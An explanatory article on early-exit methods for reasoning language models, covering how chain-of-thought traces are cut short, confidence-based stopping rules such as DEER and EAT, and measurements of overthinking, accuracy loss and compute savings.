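# Early Exit from Reasoning: When a Language Model Can Skip or Stop Its Chain of Thought, and What That Costs in Accuracy

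## How a reasoning model can be stopped early

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace can run from a few lines to many pages, and on many questions the later pages no longer change the answer. Early exit methods save computation by ending the trace before the model would, or by skipping it altogether. They are usually compared with full reasoning, in which the trace runs to its natural end. Early exit saves a lot of computation on some questions, but on others it stops the model too soon, and the model answers incorrectly where full reasoning would have produced the right answer. Most of the research is about how to tell, from an unfinished trace, when the rest is not worth generating.

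### The reasoning trace and what it costs

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a reasoning model, one reserved token opens the reasoning trace and another, the end-of-thinking marker, closes it. The answer meant for the user follows the marker. Inside the trace, the model restates the problem, tries approaches and checks results. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, describe the trace as a series of chunks, often separated by words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". The model generates the marker like any other token, so it may not appear at a sensible point, or at all. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) records a fair number of prompts on which two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family went on reasoning indefinitely without closing the trace.

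OpenAI bills reasoning tokens at the output rate, although the customer never sees them, and Anthropic's *migration guide* states the same rule for hidden thinking text. In an example reply from OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, a reasoning trace of 1,000 tokens costs four cents, and a million such traces cost $40,000. Many traces are much longer. OpenAI gives a range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

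Reasoning also takes time, since the model has to finish one token before it starts the next. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) served the open-weight model Qwen3-8B with several stopping rules and found that the time per generated token stayed between 0.98 and 1.01 of its value under full reasoning. Mean response time therefore fell roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. A fixed token limit helped the slowest requests most. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, the slowest tenth of requests took at least 139 seconds under full reasoning and at least 48 seconds with the same token limit on every question.

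### Interrupting a trace

Early exit is possible because whoever runs the model can insert the end-of-thinking marker by hand. To find out what the model would answer after only B tokens of reasoning, Dong and colleagues build a new input from the question, the first B tokens of the trace, the marker and the words "Final answer:". The model then writes a trial answer, always choosing the most likely next token, until it reaches a line break, ends its output or has written 48 tokens. This is done on a copy, so the original trace is unchanged and the model can resume reasoning at token B+1 if the decision is to continue.

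In one of their records, the ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old Allen will be in ten years. The ratio has 18 parts in total, so each part is 9, Allen is now 99, and the correct answer is 109. Qwen3-32B, a larger model of the same family, reasoned for 1,060 tokens and gave these trial answers along the way:

| Reasoning tokens kept | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
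|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The early value of 99 is Allen's present age, so the model seems to have left out the last step. The answer then passes through two more wrong values and settles at 109 by token 512. The second half of the trace only confirmed it. Stopping at 256 tokens would have returned 112, which is wrong. Stopping at 512 would have returned 109, the same correct answer as full reasoning, with 517 tokens, just under half the 1,065 that full reasoning used. Each total includes five tokens for the answer itself.

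The table is easy to read only because it shows the complete run. An observer at token 128 would have seen the same wrong answer twice in a row. Trial answers also use tokens, and a rule that took one at every point in the table and stopped at 768 would have used 28 tokens on them, for a total of 796, saving only a quarter. That count assumes a serving engine that can branch from the reasoning it has already processed. Without one, the operator has to resend the question and the trace so far for every trial answer.

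The marker and the phrase after it matter because a plain cap on output length cuts the trace without leaving the model room to answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, limited Qwen3-8B to a total of 256 tokens with thinking switched on. The trace used all 256, the average answer was zero tokens long, and accuracy was 8.4%. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports a similar collapse with the same model and limit on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The model got 87.5% correct without a trace but only 18.0% with one, even though the scoring fell back on the last number in the unfinished text. These results are poor evidence of how much the model had worked out by token 256, because it was not prompted for an answer at that point. OpenAI warns its customers that a request can reach its output limit during the reasoning, in which case they pay for a reply with no visible text.

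The wording of the request depends on the task. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) uses "Final Answer:" for mathematics and science, and for programming it opens a code block so that the model starts writing code. The marker differs between models, as *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) notes. Qwen3's developers insert a sentence in the model's voice that mentions the user's limited time and ends "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now", followed by the marker. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the ability to answer from a partial trace appeared after training on a mixture of examples with full and empty traces, although the model was not trained to do this.

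All of these methods require control over the text that goes into the model. OpenAI does not expose the raw trace, and Anthropic's interface rejects thinking blocks that a customer has edited or partly dropped. So in practice, only the provider of a closed model can cut its traces this way, and the published experiments mostly use open-weight models.

### The parts of an early-exit rule

A survey by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, breaks every rule of this kind into four parts: when to check, what to read, when to stop and how to end the trace. In simplified form the procedure is:

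```
trace = empty
repeat:
    token = next token from the model, given question and trace
    add token to trace
    if token is the end-of-thinking marker:
        leave the loop                      # natural end
    if CHECK(question, trace):              # when to check
        signal = READ(question, trace)      # what to read
        if STOP(signal):                    # when to stop
            add ENDING to trace             # how to end the trace
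            leave the loop
return the answer the model writes after trace
```

The points at which CHECK runs are called checkpoints. Dong and colleagues place 14 of them between 0 and 12,288 tokens, spaced further apart as the reasoning goes on. DEER, the rule from Yang and colleagues, instead checks when the model writes a word such as "Wait". They reason that the model has then just finished one line of thought and not yet begun another. More frequent checks catch a settled answer sooner but use more compute.

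READ produces the stopping signal, which may be the model's confidence in a trial answer, the agreement of that answer with earlier ones, or a score that a small classifier computes from the model's internal activations. The classifier requires no extra text. Trial answers in mathematics or multiple choice add only a little, averaging 4 to 11 tokens in the experiments of Dong and colleagues, provided that decoding stops at the first line break. Programming answers are much longer, averaging around 600 tokens according to Nguyen and colleagues, and usually open with boilerplate, so a short trial answer is of little use for judging whether the solution is ready.

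STOP compares the signal with a threshold. A lenient threshold stops many traces early, some of them wrongly, as at token 256 in the ages problem, while a strict one lets most traces continue.

Stopping rules also differ in how they produce the final answer. Dong and colleagues return the trial answer itself, while DEER has the model write a proper conclusion from the shortened trace. Inserting the marker at an unusual place does not always stop the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues describe models that keep deriving equations and testing alternatives after it, in the part of the output reserved for the answer. When that happens, the longer answer offsets some of the tokens cut from the trace, so counting only trace tokens overstates the saving.

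### Before, at a fixed length, or during

An operator can take the decision to cut reasoning short at three different moments.

A gate is applied before the trace begins. If the result is to skip reasoning, the model receives a trace that is already closed, either empty or holding a stock sentence such as "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and answers directly. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, treat this as early exit at step zero, with the same test applied once. They consider it the harder problem because the test has no reasoning about the question to go on. A direct answer differs slightly from a trial answer at zero tokens because it leaves room for working in the visible text. Replies without a trace averaged 153 tokens in the GSM8K runs of *The Coupling Tax*, whereas the 99 in the ages problem had to fit in four or five.

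A static budget sets one token limit for every question. In the pseudocode, CHECK runs once, at token B, and STOP always returns true. Qwen3 lets users set such a limit, and so does vLLM, a widely used serving engine. The Mellum2 evaluation used vLLM's version, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, to get answers from runs that never closed their traces. A static budget needs no signal and interrupts the model at most once, so it adds little computation. However, it doesn't adjust to the question. For the ages problem, a budget of 512 is about right, 256 gives a wrong answer and 1,024 saves almost no tokens, but the next question may need a very different budget. In the runs of Dong and colleagues, Qwen3-32B averaged 932 reasoning tokens on GSM8K and 4,943 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

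The pseudocode is written for an exit during thinking, where the trace is checked as it grows and reasoning can stop at a different point for each question. Of the three methods, this one uses the most information, but it requires repeated checks.

### Origins

Methods that spend less computation on easy inputs predate reasoning models. *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) added small classifiers to the intermediate layers of image-recognition networks. If a classifier's output had low entropy, meaning that it assigned nearly all the probability to one label, the image skipped the remaining layers. With a small network for handwritten digits, 94% of images exited at the first branch, and classification on an ordinary processor ran 5.4 times as fast with no loss of accuracy. With a deeper network and harder images, 45% of images went through to the last layer, the speedup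 was 1.9 times, and accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%.

Engineers later applied the method to language models, where "early exit" still often has this older meaning. Exiting at an early layer reduces the computation for a single token, because the model predicts it with only some of its layers, but it doesn't shorten the text. Ending a trace early reduces the number of tokens, each of which takes as much computation as before. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) accordingly calls the question of when to stop a trace "partially orthogonal" to the work on layers. The layer method has also become less useful. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) calculated how much layer computation a model could skip, with an accuracy loss of at most about 5%, if the exit rule had advance information on how closely each layer matched the last one.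 On GSM8K, Llama2-7B could skip 2.1% and the newer Qwen3-8B 0.6%. OpenAI's open-weight 20-billion-parameter model was an exception at 4.5%, though that is still a small saving for an idealised rule.

Cutting the written trace became a standard technique in early 2025 with the model s1 and a method its developers called budget forcing. When a trace reached a maximum length, they appended the end-of-thinking marker and "Final Answer:". To enforce a minimum length, they blocked the marker and added "Wait", which prompted the model to check its work or try another approach. A few months later, Yang and colleagues reused both techniques, but treated "Wait" as a signal that it might be time to end the trace instead of a way to prolong it. They objected that budget forcing sets a fixed limit, whereas the best place to stop varies from problem to problem and appears to depend on the problem's difficulty.

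## What makes an input easy for a model

A rule that adapts to difficulty has to distinguish easy questions from hard ones, and "easy" can mean at least four things. The model's direct answer may be correct, in which case the reasoning trace adds nothing. Its trial answer may settle early, making the rest of the trace unnecessary. The model may be confident early, with nearly all its probability on one answer. Or people may find the question simple. A gate that skips reasoning relies on the direct answer being correct, while rules that stop a trace partway rely on settled answers or on confidence. A customer who chooses by hand which requests deserve reasoning will probably go by what seems simple to people. These properties often occur together, but for any two of them, a question can have one without the other.

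### Where the meanings come apart

A model with no useful knowledge about a four-option science question will still guess the right option about one time in four. Its confidence in that lucky answer is low, and its trial answers may switch between options as the trace goes on. If a test scored only a single direct answer, a lucky guess would make the question count as easy, although the model's next guess would probably be wrong.

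An answer can also stay the same from one checkpoint to the next without the model being confident in it. Suppose that at every checkpoint the model gives option B a probability of 40% and each of the other three 20%. If each trial answer is the most likely token, it will be B every time. A rule based on agreement between trial answers would stop the reasoning, while a rule that requires 90% confidence would let it continue.

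In the best-known example of a confident wrong answer, a Mastodon user who wanted to wash a car asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Gemini reply that calls walking "definitely faster and more convenient". This wording gives the user no hint of doubt, although it is not a measured probability.

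Wu and colleagues wrote 1,145 questions of this kind, each asking for something that an everyday fact makes impossible, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. These are worst-case rates, because the selection favoured questions that a strong reasoning model had already failed. More reasoning would not necessarily help, since in 44% of the questions GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem and then carried out the request anyway.

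Counting letters in a word is another task that people find simple. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) took 64 direct answers to each question from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored the most common one. It was correct for 55.8% of the questions they asked in Chinese, compared with 99.2% after reasoning. In one example, the direct answer was 2. The model reached the correct count of 3 in the first chunk of its trace but kept rechecking, so a very short trace would have been enough.

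They show the same pattern on a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. The guess was about 20, and the first chunk of the trace reached the correct answer, 211. Few people would find that problem simple, but the model reached the answer early. A model can also be confident on a question that people find hard if the question only requires recall. Most people would have to look up the atomic number of hafnium, but a large model can usually give 72 immediately and with high probability.

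Human intuition is a weak guide to what a model can do without reasoning, and models are not much better at judging what people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' difficulty estimates with how much students actually struggled. The rank correlation was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1, and the models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on word puzzles. They missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people found them easily.

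### Trace length and overthinking

Trace length might seem a better measure of difficulty, since it comes from the model itself. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models write longer traces on problems they get wrong more often. Length also tracks human effort on some tasks. In the content-moderation experiment of *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), participants and models chose between two offensive posts. People took longest, and models used the most reasoning tokens, when both posts contained the same slur or similarly offensive slurs.

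The length of a reasoning trace also includes overthinking, or reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. Dang and colleagues split questions into two halves by how far the direct answers lay from the answer after reasoning. Traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger gap, although within a task the model tended to reach its first answer after about the same amount of reasoning in both halves. To test whether the first guess caused the extra length, they deleted the question from the input of a 14-billion-parameter model as soon as its trace contained an answer. The model wrote 31% to 53% less from that point on. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 93.2% on letter counting in English and rose from 63.3% to 66.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. A long trace can therefore reflect a misleading first guess as well as a difficult problem.

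### Cutting a trace to find the answer

A more direct method is to cut the trace and check whether the model still answers correctly. Yang and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in the study that motivated DEER. They took complete traces with more than five chunks, kept between 20% and 90% of the chunks, and had the model answer from what was left. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 60.8% of the answers that were correct with full reasoning stayed correct with only 20% of it. On GPQA-Diamond, the share was 35.1%.

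Random guessing among four options would be correct 25% of the time, which makes the second figure less impressive. If the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it had worked out the answer in only about 13% of cases. However, dropping the shortest traces probably removed many of the easiest questions, so the shares for the complete benchmarks may be higher.

The same study found AIME problems that a model solved only when its trace was cut short. A full account of overthinking therefore has to measure both the tokens wasted and the accuracy lost. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measure both with a procedure they call step-wise truncation probing. For each question they generate 16 traces and divide each trace at blank lines into steps of about 256 tokens. They cut the trace before the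 first step and after every step, then generate 16 answers from each cut, keeping the reasoning before it fixed.

Let L(k) be the number of reasoning tokens kept after k steps, P(k) the share of the 16 answers that are correct, and n the number of steps in the full trace. The reference point k\* is the earliest cut at which P(k) reaches its highest value. Two measures follow:

- Overthinking ratio: OR = 1 − L(k\*)/L(n)
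- Accuracy degradation: AD = P(k\*) − P(n)

An invented trace of five steps shows how they work.

| Steps kept, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens kept, L(k) | 0 | 250 | 500 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Correct answers out of 16 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 12 |

The highest accuracy, 14/16 or 87.5%, occurs after two steps and again after three, so k\* is 2. OR is 1 − 500/1,250 = 60%, so the model wrote 60% of its reasoning after the best point. AD is 87.5% − 75% = 12.5 percentage points.

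Guan and colleagues applied this to 963 questions and six open-weight models and collected 92,448 traces. The table shows averages across the models. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming tasks, and the AIME group combines the 2024 to 2026 contests.

| Benchmark | Correct with no trace | Correct with full reasoning | Mean reasoning tokens | OR | AD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 3,678 | 78.8% | 1.83 |
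| GPQA-Diamond | 37.0% | 63.2% | 5,668 | 61.4% | 16.98 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.8% | 62.1% | 10,659 | 59.9% | 12.42 |
| AIME | 13.1% | 67.2% | 13,121 | 57.2% | 4.88 |
| Mean | 36.3% | 71.8% | 8,281 | 64.3% | 9.03 |

On average, nearly two thirds of the reasoning came after the point where measured accuracy was highest, and final accuracy was 9 points lower than at that point. But models did not lose more accuracy on the benchmarks where more of their reasoning was redundant. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between redundant reasoning (OR) and accuracy loss (AD) was −0.33. MATH-500 had the most redundant reasoning and the smallest loss, while GPQA-Diamond had a lower OR and a loss nine times as large.

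A high OR can mean that a question is easy for the model or that the model never answers it correctly. If all answers are correct at every cut, k\* is 0 and OR is 100%. The same happens if all answers are wrong at every cut, because the highest accuracy is then zero, which the earliest cut already reaches. The averages include both kinds of trace, so the reasoning in both counts as overthinking. An operator could save tokens on both kinds of question.

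The results also vary greatly by model. With no trace, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 0.6% of the AIME problems and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 24.2%. With full reasoning, the Qwen3 model did better, solving 75.6% to the DeepSeek model's 62.9%. So a model can fail to answer a problem directly when another model succeeds, even if the first is more accurate with full reasoning. Some of the difference may come from how much each model works out in its visible answer, which could run to 4,096 tokens.

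Two traces from the same model on the same question differed on average by 20.2 percentage points in OR and 10.1 points in AD. One attempt may find a good approach at once while another starts with a wrong one. How easy an input is therefore depends partly on the trace, not only on the question. A gate cannot use this variation because it decides before the trace exists, which helps explain why ideal exit rules outperform ideal gates in the same study. But some of the 20-point difference in OR must be measurement error, since 16 answers per cut do not locate k\* exactly.

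### How much of the measured loss is noise

The error in locating k\* raises a more serious objection to AD, because AD uses the highest of many noisy accuracy estimates. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 75% at each of ten cuts, including the last, so the extra reasoning neither helps nor harms. With 16 answers per cut, the highest of the ten measured accuracies will average about 90%. AD would then average about 15 points even though the true accuracy never fell.

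The effect is largest when the model's answers are a mix of correct and wrong, because choosing among answers that are all correct or all wrong cannot change accuracy. This alone would tend to make AD larger on GPQA-Diamond than on MATH-500, where most answers are correct by the end.

Guan and colleagues checked how much the number of answers matters by discarding some of those they had recorded and recomputing both measures.

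| Answers per cut | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 74.7% | 69.1% | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| AD (points) | 11.07 | 9.87 | 9.34 | 9.03 |

Both measures fall as the number of answers, m, grows, so the objection is correct about the direction of the error. Chance error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, and the four AD values lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against 1/√m. Extending that line to an unlimited number of answers gives an AD of about 7 points. Guan and colleagues do not make this rough extrapolation, but it suggests that noise accounts for perhaps a fifth of the reported loss. OR is more sensitive to noise, because with few answers an early cut can easily get a perfect score by luck. The same extrapolation gives an OR near 50%, though the four OR values fit a line less well.

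The reported 95% interval for AD, 8.36 to 9.72 points, reflects the choice of questions and traces but does not account for this error, because it holds the recorded answers fixed. A cleaner estimate would use half of the answers to choose k\* and the other half to measure accuracy at k\*.

### When more reasoning turns a right answer wrong

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens but leaves a correct answer in place, from harmful overthinking, in which the model reaches a correct answer and then replaces it with a wrong one. In one of their examples, a model correctly counts six missing bricks in a picture of a wall, then misreads the right-hand side and changes its answer to five. In another, a model correctly answers that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, then switches to herring,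 even though it explains that herring would increase. They sorted 4,842 such failures by cause, from models that work with images and text. Misread images and faulty logic caused most of them, and arithmetic errors were not the leading cause for any combination of model and benchmark.

They take a trial answer after every line of the trace and count a case as harmful if any trial answer was correct but the final answer was wrong. By this count, Qwen3 lost a correct answer on 22.1% of GPQA questions and 33.3% of AIME 2025 problems. These rates are very high, but the traces averaged 126 lines on GPQA and 373 on AIME, so the model had many chances to be right once. If it switches between two options and one of them is correct, at least one trial answer will almost certainly be correct.

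Caldarella and colleagues reply that if luck were responsible, multiple-choice questions should show more harm than free-form ones, but they found 11% for multiple-choice and 24% for free-form. This is fair evidence against blind guessing among options, but it does not show that the model had settled on the correct answer before losing it, since a free-form trace can also include the right value as one of several candidates.

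Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, tested the effect of further reasoning without selecting cases by how they end. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500 and took a trial answer every 512 tokens. If a trace had a correct trial answer within its first 2,048 tokens, they generated four new continuations from the earliest checkpoint with a correct answer. This gave 379 starting points. The continuations ended correctly 96.4% of the time, so accuracy was 3.6 points lower than if the model had stopped at the checkpoint (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the starting points, all four continuations kept the correct answer.

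In a larger sample of 2,936 traces on the harder MATH-500 problems, 3.4% had a correct answer early and ended wrong. Ten of the 367 problems produced 40% of these cases. When one trace had lost a correct answer, other traces of the same problem did so 23.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% when the first trace had kept its correct answer. Some problems are therefore prone to this failure, although most attempts at them don't fail this way.

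The frequency of checks explains part of the difference between 3.4% and the rates Caldarella and colleagues reported. On 240 traces, Zhou and colleagues counted five losses with checks every 1,024 or 512 tokens and seven with checks every 256, because more frequent checks caught correct answers that appeared only briefly. The models and questions also differ, so check frequency is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

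A trial answer can be wrong even when the reasoning as a whole is sound. At 90 of the points with a correct answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence into the trace that announced an error and gave a wrong value as the correction. Trial answers taken immediately afterwards, as if the model had stopped there, were correct only 32.2% of the time. When the model continued reasoning, its final answer was correct in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence.

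Their work also weakens a common argument that long reasoning does harm. Accuracy among traces still running often falls as the token count rises, but this can happen without any answer changing, because traces with correct answers finish and leave the group. If three of four running traces have the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the rest drops from 75% to 50%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among running traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The loss of finished traces lowered it by 16.8 points, while the traces that continued improved by 8.5 points.

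All of this limits how much accuracy an early exit could gain. Zhou and colleagues calculated the result of stopping every trace at its best checkpoint, chosen using the correct answers. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one, and used 39% fewer tokens. For mathematics problems and models of this size, stopping early is thus mainly a way to save computation. A practical rule has to work without the correct answers and can easily lose more accuracy than the roughly two points gained here.

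## Stopping when the model is confident in a trial answer

If a model gives its trial answer a very high probability, the rest of the trace may be unnecessary. DEER uses this probability as its stopping signal. It needs no training, only access to the model's token probabilities, and many later rules of this kind use it as their point of comparison. The procedure that Yang and colleagues describe has four steps:

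1. The model reasons until it writes "Wait".
2. DEER replaces "Wait" with a prompt for the final answer. The prompt ends by opening an answer box, so the model goes straight to the answer.
3. The model writes a trial answer, and DEER combines the probabilities of its tokens into a confidence score, C.
4. If C is above the threshold λ, DEER inserts the end-of-thinking marker and the model writes its conclusion. If not, DEER discards the trial answer and the model resumes from "Wait".

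In one DEER example, the task is to express a double infinite sum in terms of two simpler sums, p and q. The model reaches the correct answer, p − q, before its first "Wait". DEER stops the reasoning there and finishes with 1,037 tokens. With full reasoning, the model tries other approaches, resolves a contradiction and gives the same answer after more than 5,000 tokens.

### Calculating the confidence score

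In the published version, Yang and colleagues define confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the trial answer, and pᵢ is the probability of the model's most likely token at position i. The first preprint used the ordinary average instead.

Suppose the trial answer is 109, with one token for each digit, and λ is 0.95. The probabilities below are invented.

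| Checkpoint | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | Geometric mean | Ordinary average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.852 | 0.860 | Continue |
| Later | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.956 | 0.957 | Stop |

A score of 0.956 is an average per token, not a 95.6% chance that the answer is correct. The model's probability for the complete answer in the second row is the product of its three token probabilities, 0.87. Longer answers can pass the rule with a lower product. A 20-token answer can pass with a total probability of only 0.36.

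The two averages hardly differ for a three-digit number, but they can differ a lot for a long answer. If 19 of 20 tokens are certain, the ordinary average is at least 0.95 however unlikely the last token is, while the geometric mean reaches 0.95 only if that token has a probability of at least about 0.36. Computer programs are an extreme case because they contain many predictable lines, such as a closing return statement. Yang and colleagues found that these lines hide the uncertainty in the few tokens that matter. In a program of several hundred tokens, even the geometric mean can stay high when a few tokens are uncertain.

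The code repository for *DEER* (2025) describes Qwen3 models as overconfident and adds a second condition for stopping them, which is that the model must write the end-of-thinking marker by itself after the trial answer. The score also depends on the wording of the prompt, especially in small models. A variant called DEER-Pro therefore takes trial answers with several prompts, calculates the mean of their scores, and subtracts the average deviation from that mean. If four prompts give 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.83, the mean is 0.95 and the average deviation is 0.06. The adjusted score of 0.89 is too low to stop, so the model continues reasoning.

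### DEER's results and the baselines behind them

In the first preprint, from April 2025, Yang and colleagues tested DEER on four models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger model R1. They used 500 questions from MATH-500, 198 from GPQA-Diamond, 40 from the AMC 2023 mathematics contests and 30 from AIME 2024. Each model answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next token. The table shows simple averages across the four benchmarks, with length in words.

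| Model size | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, DEER | Length, full reasoning | Length, DEER | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 70.5% | 74.6% | 3,785 | 2,398 | −37% |
| 14B | 67.6% | 69.3% | 3,850 | 2,180 | −43% |
| 7B | 51.9% | 57.6% | 2,871 | 2,024 | −30% |
| 1.5B | 34.1% | 36.9% | 3,457 | 2,389 | −31% |

These averages give the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 500 from MATH-500. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on that test and 0.8 points in the overall average. The 32B model gained 6.6 points on AIME by solving two more problems, and the 14B model lost 5 points on AMC 2023 by solving two fewer. If all 768 questions are weighted equally, the 32B model improved from 594 correct answers to 614, a gain of 2.6 points instead of 4.1. It got 21 more answers right on GPQA-Diamond and two more on AIME, but three fewer on MATH-500.

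DEER's gain on GPQA depends on a weak baseline. In the preprint, the 32B model scored 48.5% with full reasoning and 59.1% with DEER. *Think Just Enough* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) ran the same model three times per question with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Full reasoning then scored 62.1% and DEER 63.8%, so DEER's advantage shrank from 10.6 points to 1.7. A model that always chooses the most likely token can get stuck in a loop, and Yang and colleagues show a trace that kept checking two conflicting results and never gave an answer. Such failures lower the score for full reasoning and make any rule that stops earlier look better.

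A low output cap has a similar effect, because it cuts off long traces that might have ended correctly. The preprint capped output at 16,384 tokens. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, tested DEER with that cap and with one twice as high. They used 60 AIME problems and 15 traces per problem. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

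| Output cap (tokens) | Full reasoning | DEER | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 70.6% | 70.3% | −0.3 |
| 32,768 | 76.0% | 71.3% | −4.7 |

Doubling the cap raised full reasoning's accuracy by 5.4 points and DEER's by only 1.0. The lower cap removes much of full reasoning's advantage, which is the only reason DEER seems to lose almost no accuracy on these problems. DEER's accuracy loss relative to full reasoning also grew with the higher cap for the other three models, though by less than a point. In these tests, a trace that reached the cap still had to give an answer. Scoring unfinished traces as wrong would have lowered full reasoning's accuracy further.

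The version published at ICLR 2026 covers 11 models and 10 benchmarks. Yang and colleagues report that DEER shortened reasoning by 19.1% to 80.1% on average and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 5.0 points. The largest reduction was on programming tasks, and the smallest was for the model QwQ-32B, which does not always stop reasoning at the end-of-thinking marker. The code repository lists a 16,000-token budget for its results on 11 models, so the accuracy gains may be partly due to this cap.

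With the 7B model on MATH-500, setting the threshold λ to 0.90 lowered accuracy significantly for a small extra saving, and setting it to 1.0 lengthened traces and also lowered accuracy. Values from 0.94 to 0.97 gave similar results. This test used one of the benchmarks in the main results, so it does not show that 0.95 suits other kinds of questions. An operator can instead choose λ on a calibration set to keep lost answers below a stated limit.

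More frequent checks increase the risk of stopping on a wrong answer. When Yang and colleagues had DEER check at "Alternatively" instead of "Wait", the 14B model's average accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.6%, but the reduction in length fell from 43% to 31%. Full traces contained about 34 chunks when divided at "Wait" and 10 when divided at "Alternatively". If a wrong trial answer had an independent 2% chance of passing the threshold at each check, the chance of at least one passing would be 50% over 34 checks and 18% over ten. Checks on the same trace are not independent, but the risk still accumulates. The advantage of "Alternatively" may not be general, because Kim and colleagues got better results with "Wait" when they used a different confidence signal.

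A shorter trace does not guarantee a faster reply. In the preprint, DEER reduced response time by 43% to 47% on two mathematics benchmarks. In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested DEER with vLLM. Response time rose from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds on MATH-500 and from 8.3 to 15.6 seconds on AMC, although the model wrote fewer tokens. The slowdown came from the implementation, which made all the questions in a batch wait for one another before each check. An engine that handles each question separately would avoid it.

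### Other ways to read the model's confidence

A complete trial answer may not be necessary. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, append the end-of-thinking marker to a copy of the trace and read the entropy of the one token that would follow:

EAT = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The sum runs over every token the model could write next. If only two tokens are possible, the entropy is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.06 when their probabilities are 99% and 1%. The calculation takes about as much time as generating one token. Wang and colleagues found that this entropy tends to fall and then level off at about the point where accuracy stops improving. They offer possible explanations for this pattern but no proof.

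Their rule stops when the entropy becomes stable. After every paragraph, it updates a moving average M and a moving variance V:

- M ← (1 − α)M + α × EAT
- V ← (1 − α)V + α(EAT − M)²

An α of about 0.2 gives most weight to the last five or so readings. The trace ends when V, corrected for its starting value, falls below a threshold. The rule depends on how much the entropy changes, not how high it is, so it can also end a trace while the model is still uncertain. This could save many tokens on questions the model would never solve, but it could also stop a slow attempt that was about to succeed.

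Wang and colleagues used EAT to save 12% to 22% of tokens on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 without losing accuracy. EAT did much worse when Hosseini and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-14B on four benchmarks. It lowered average accuracy from 83.3% to 78.5% and saved 16% of tokens, after counting the tokens used by the checks. In the same tests, DEER scored 79.6% and saved 38%.

With EAT, a second model can calculate the entropy from the text of the trace, so the operator doesn't need the reasoning model's token probabilities. Wang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model should stop, and a local 4-billion-parameter model to do the same for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The operator must still be able to see the trace, which OpenAI, for example, does not show its customers.

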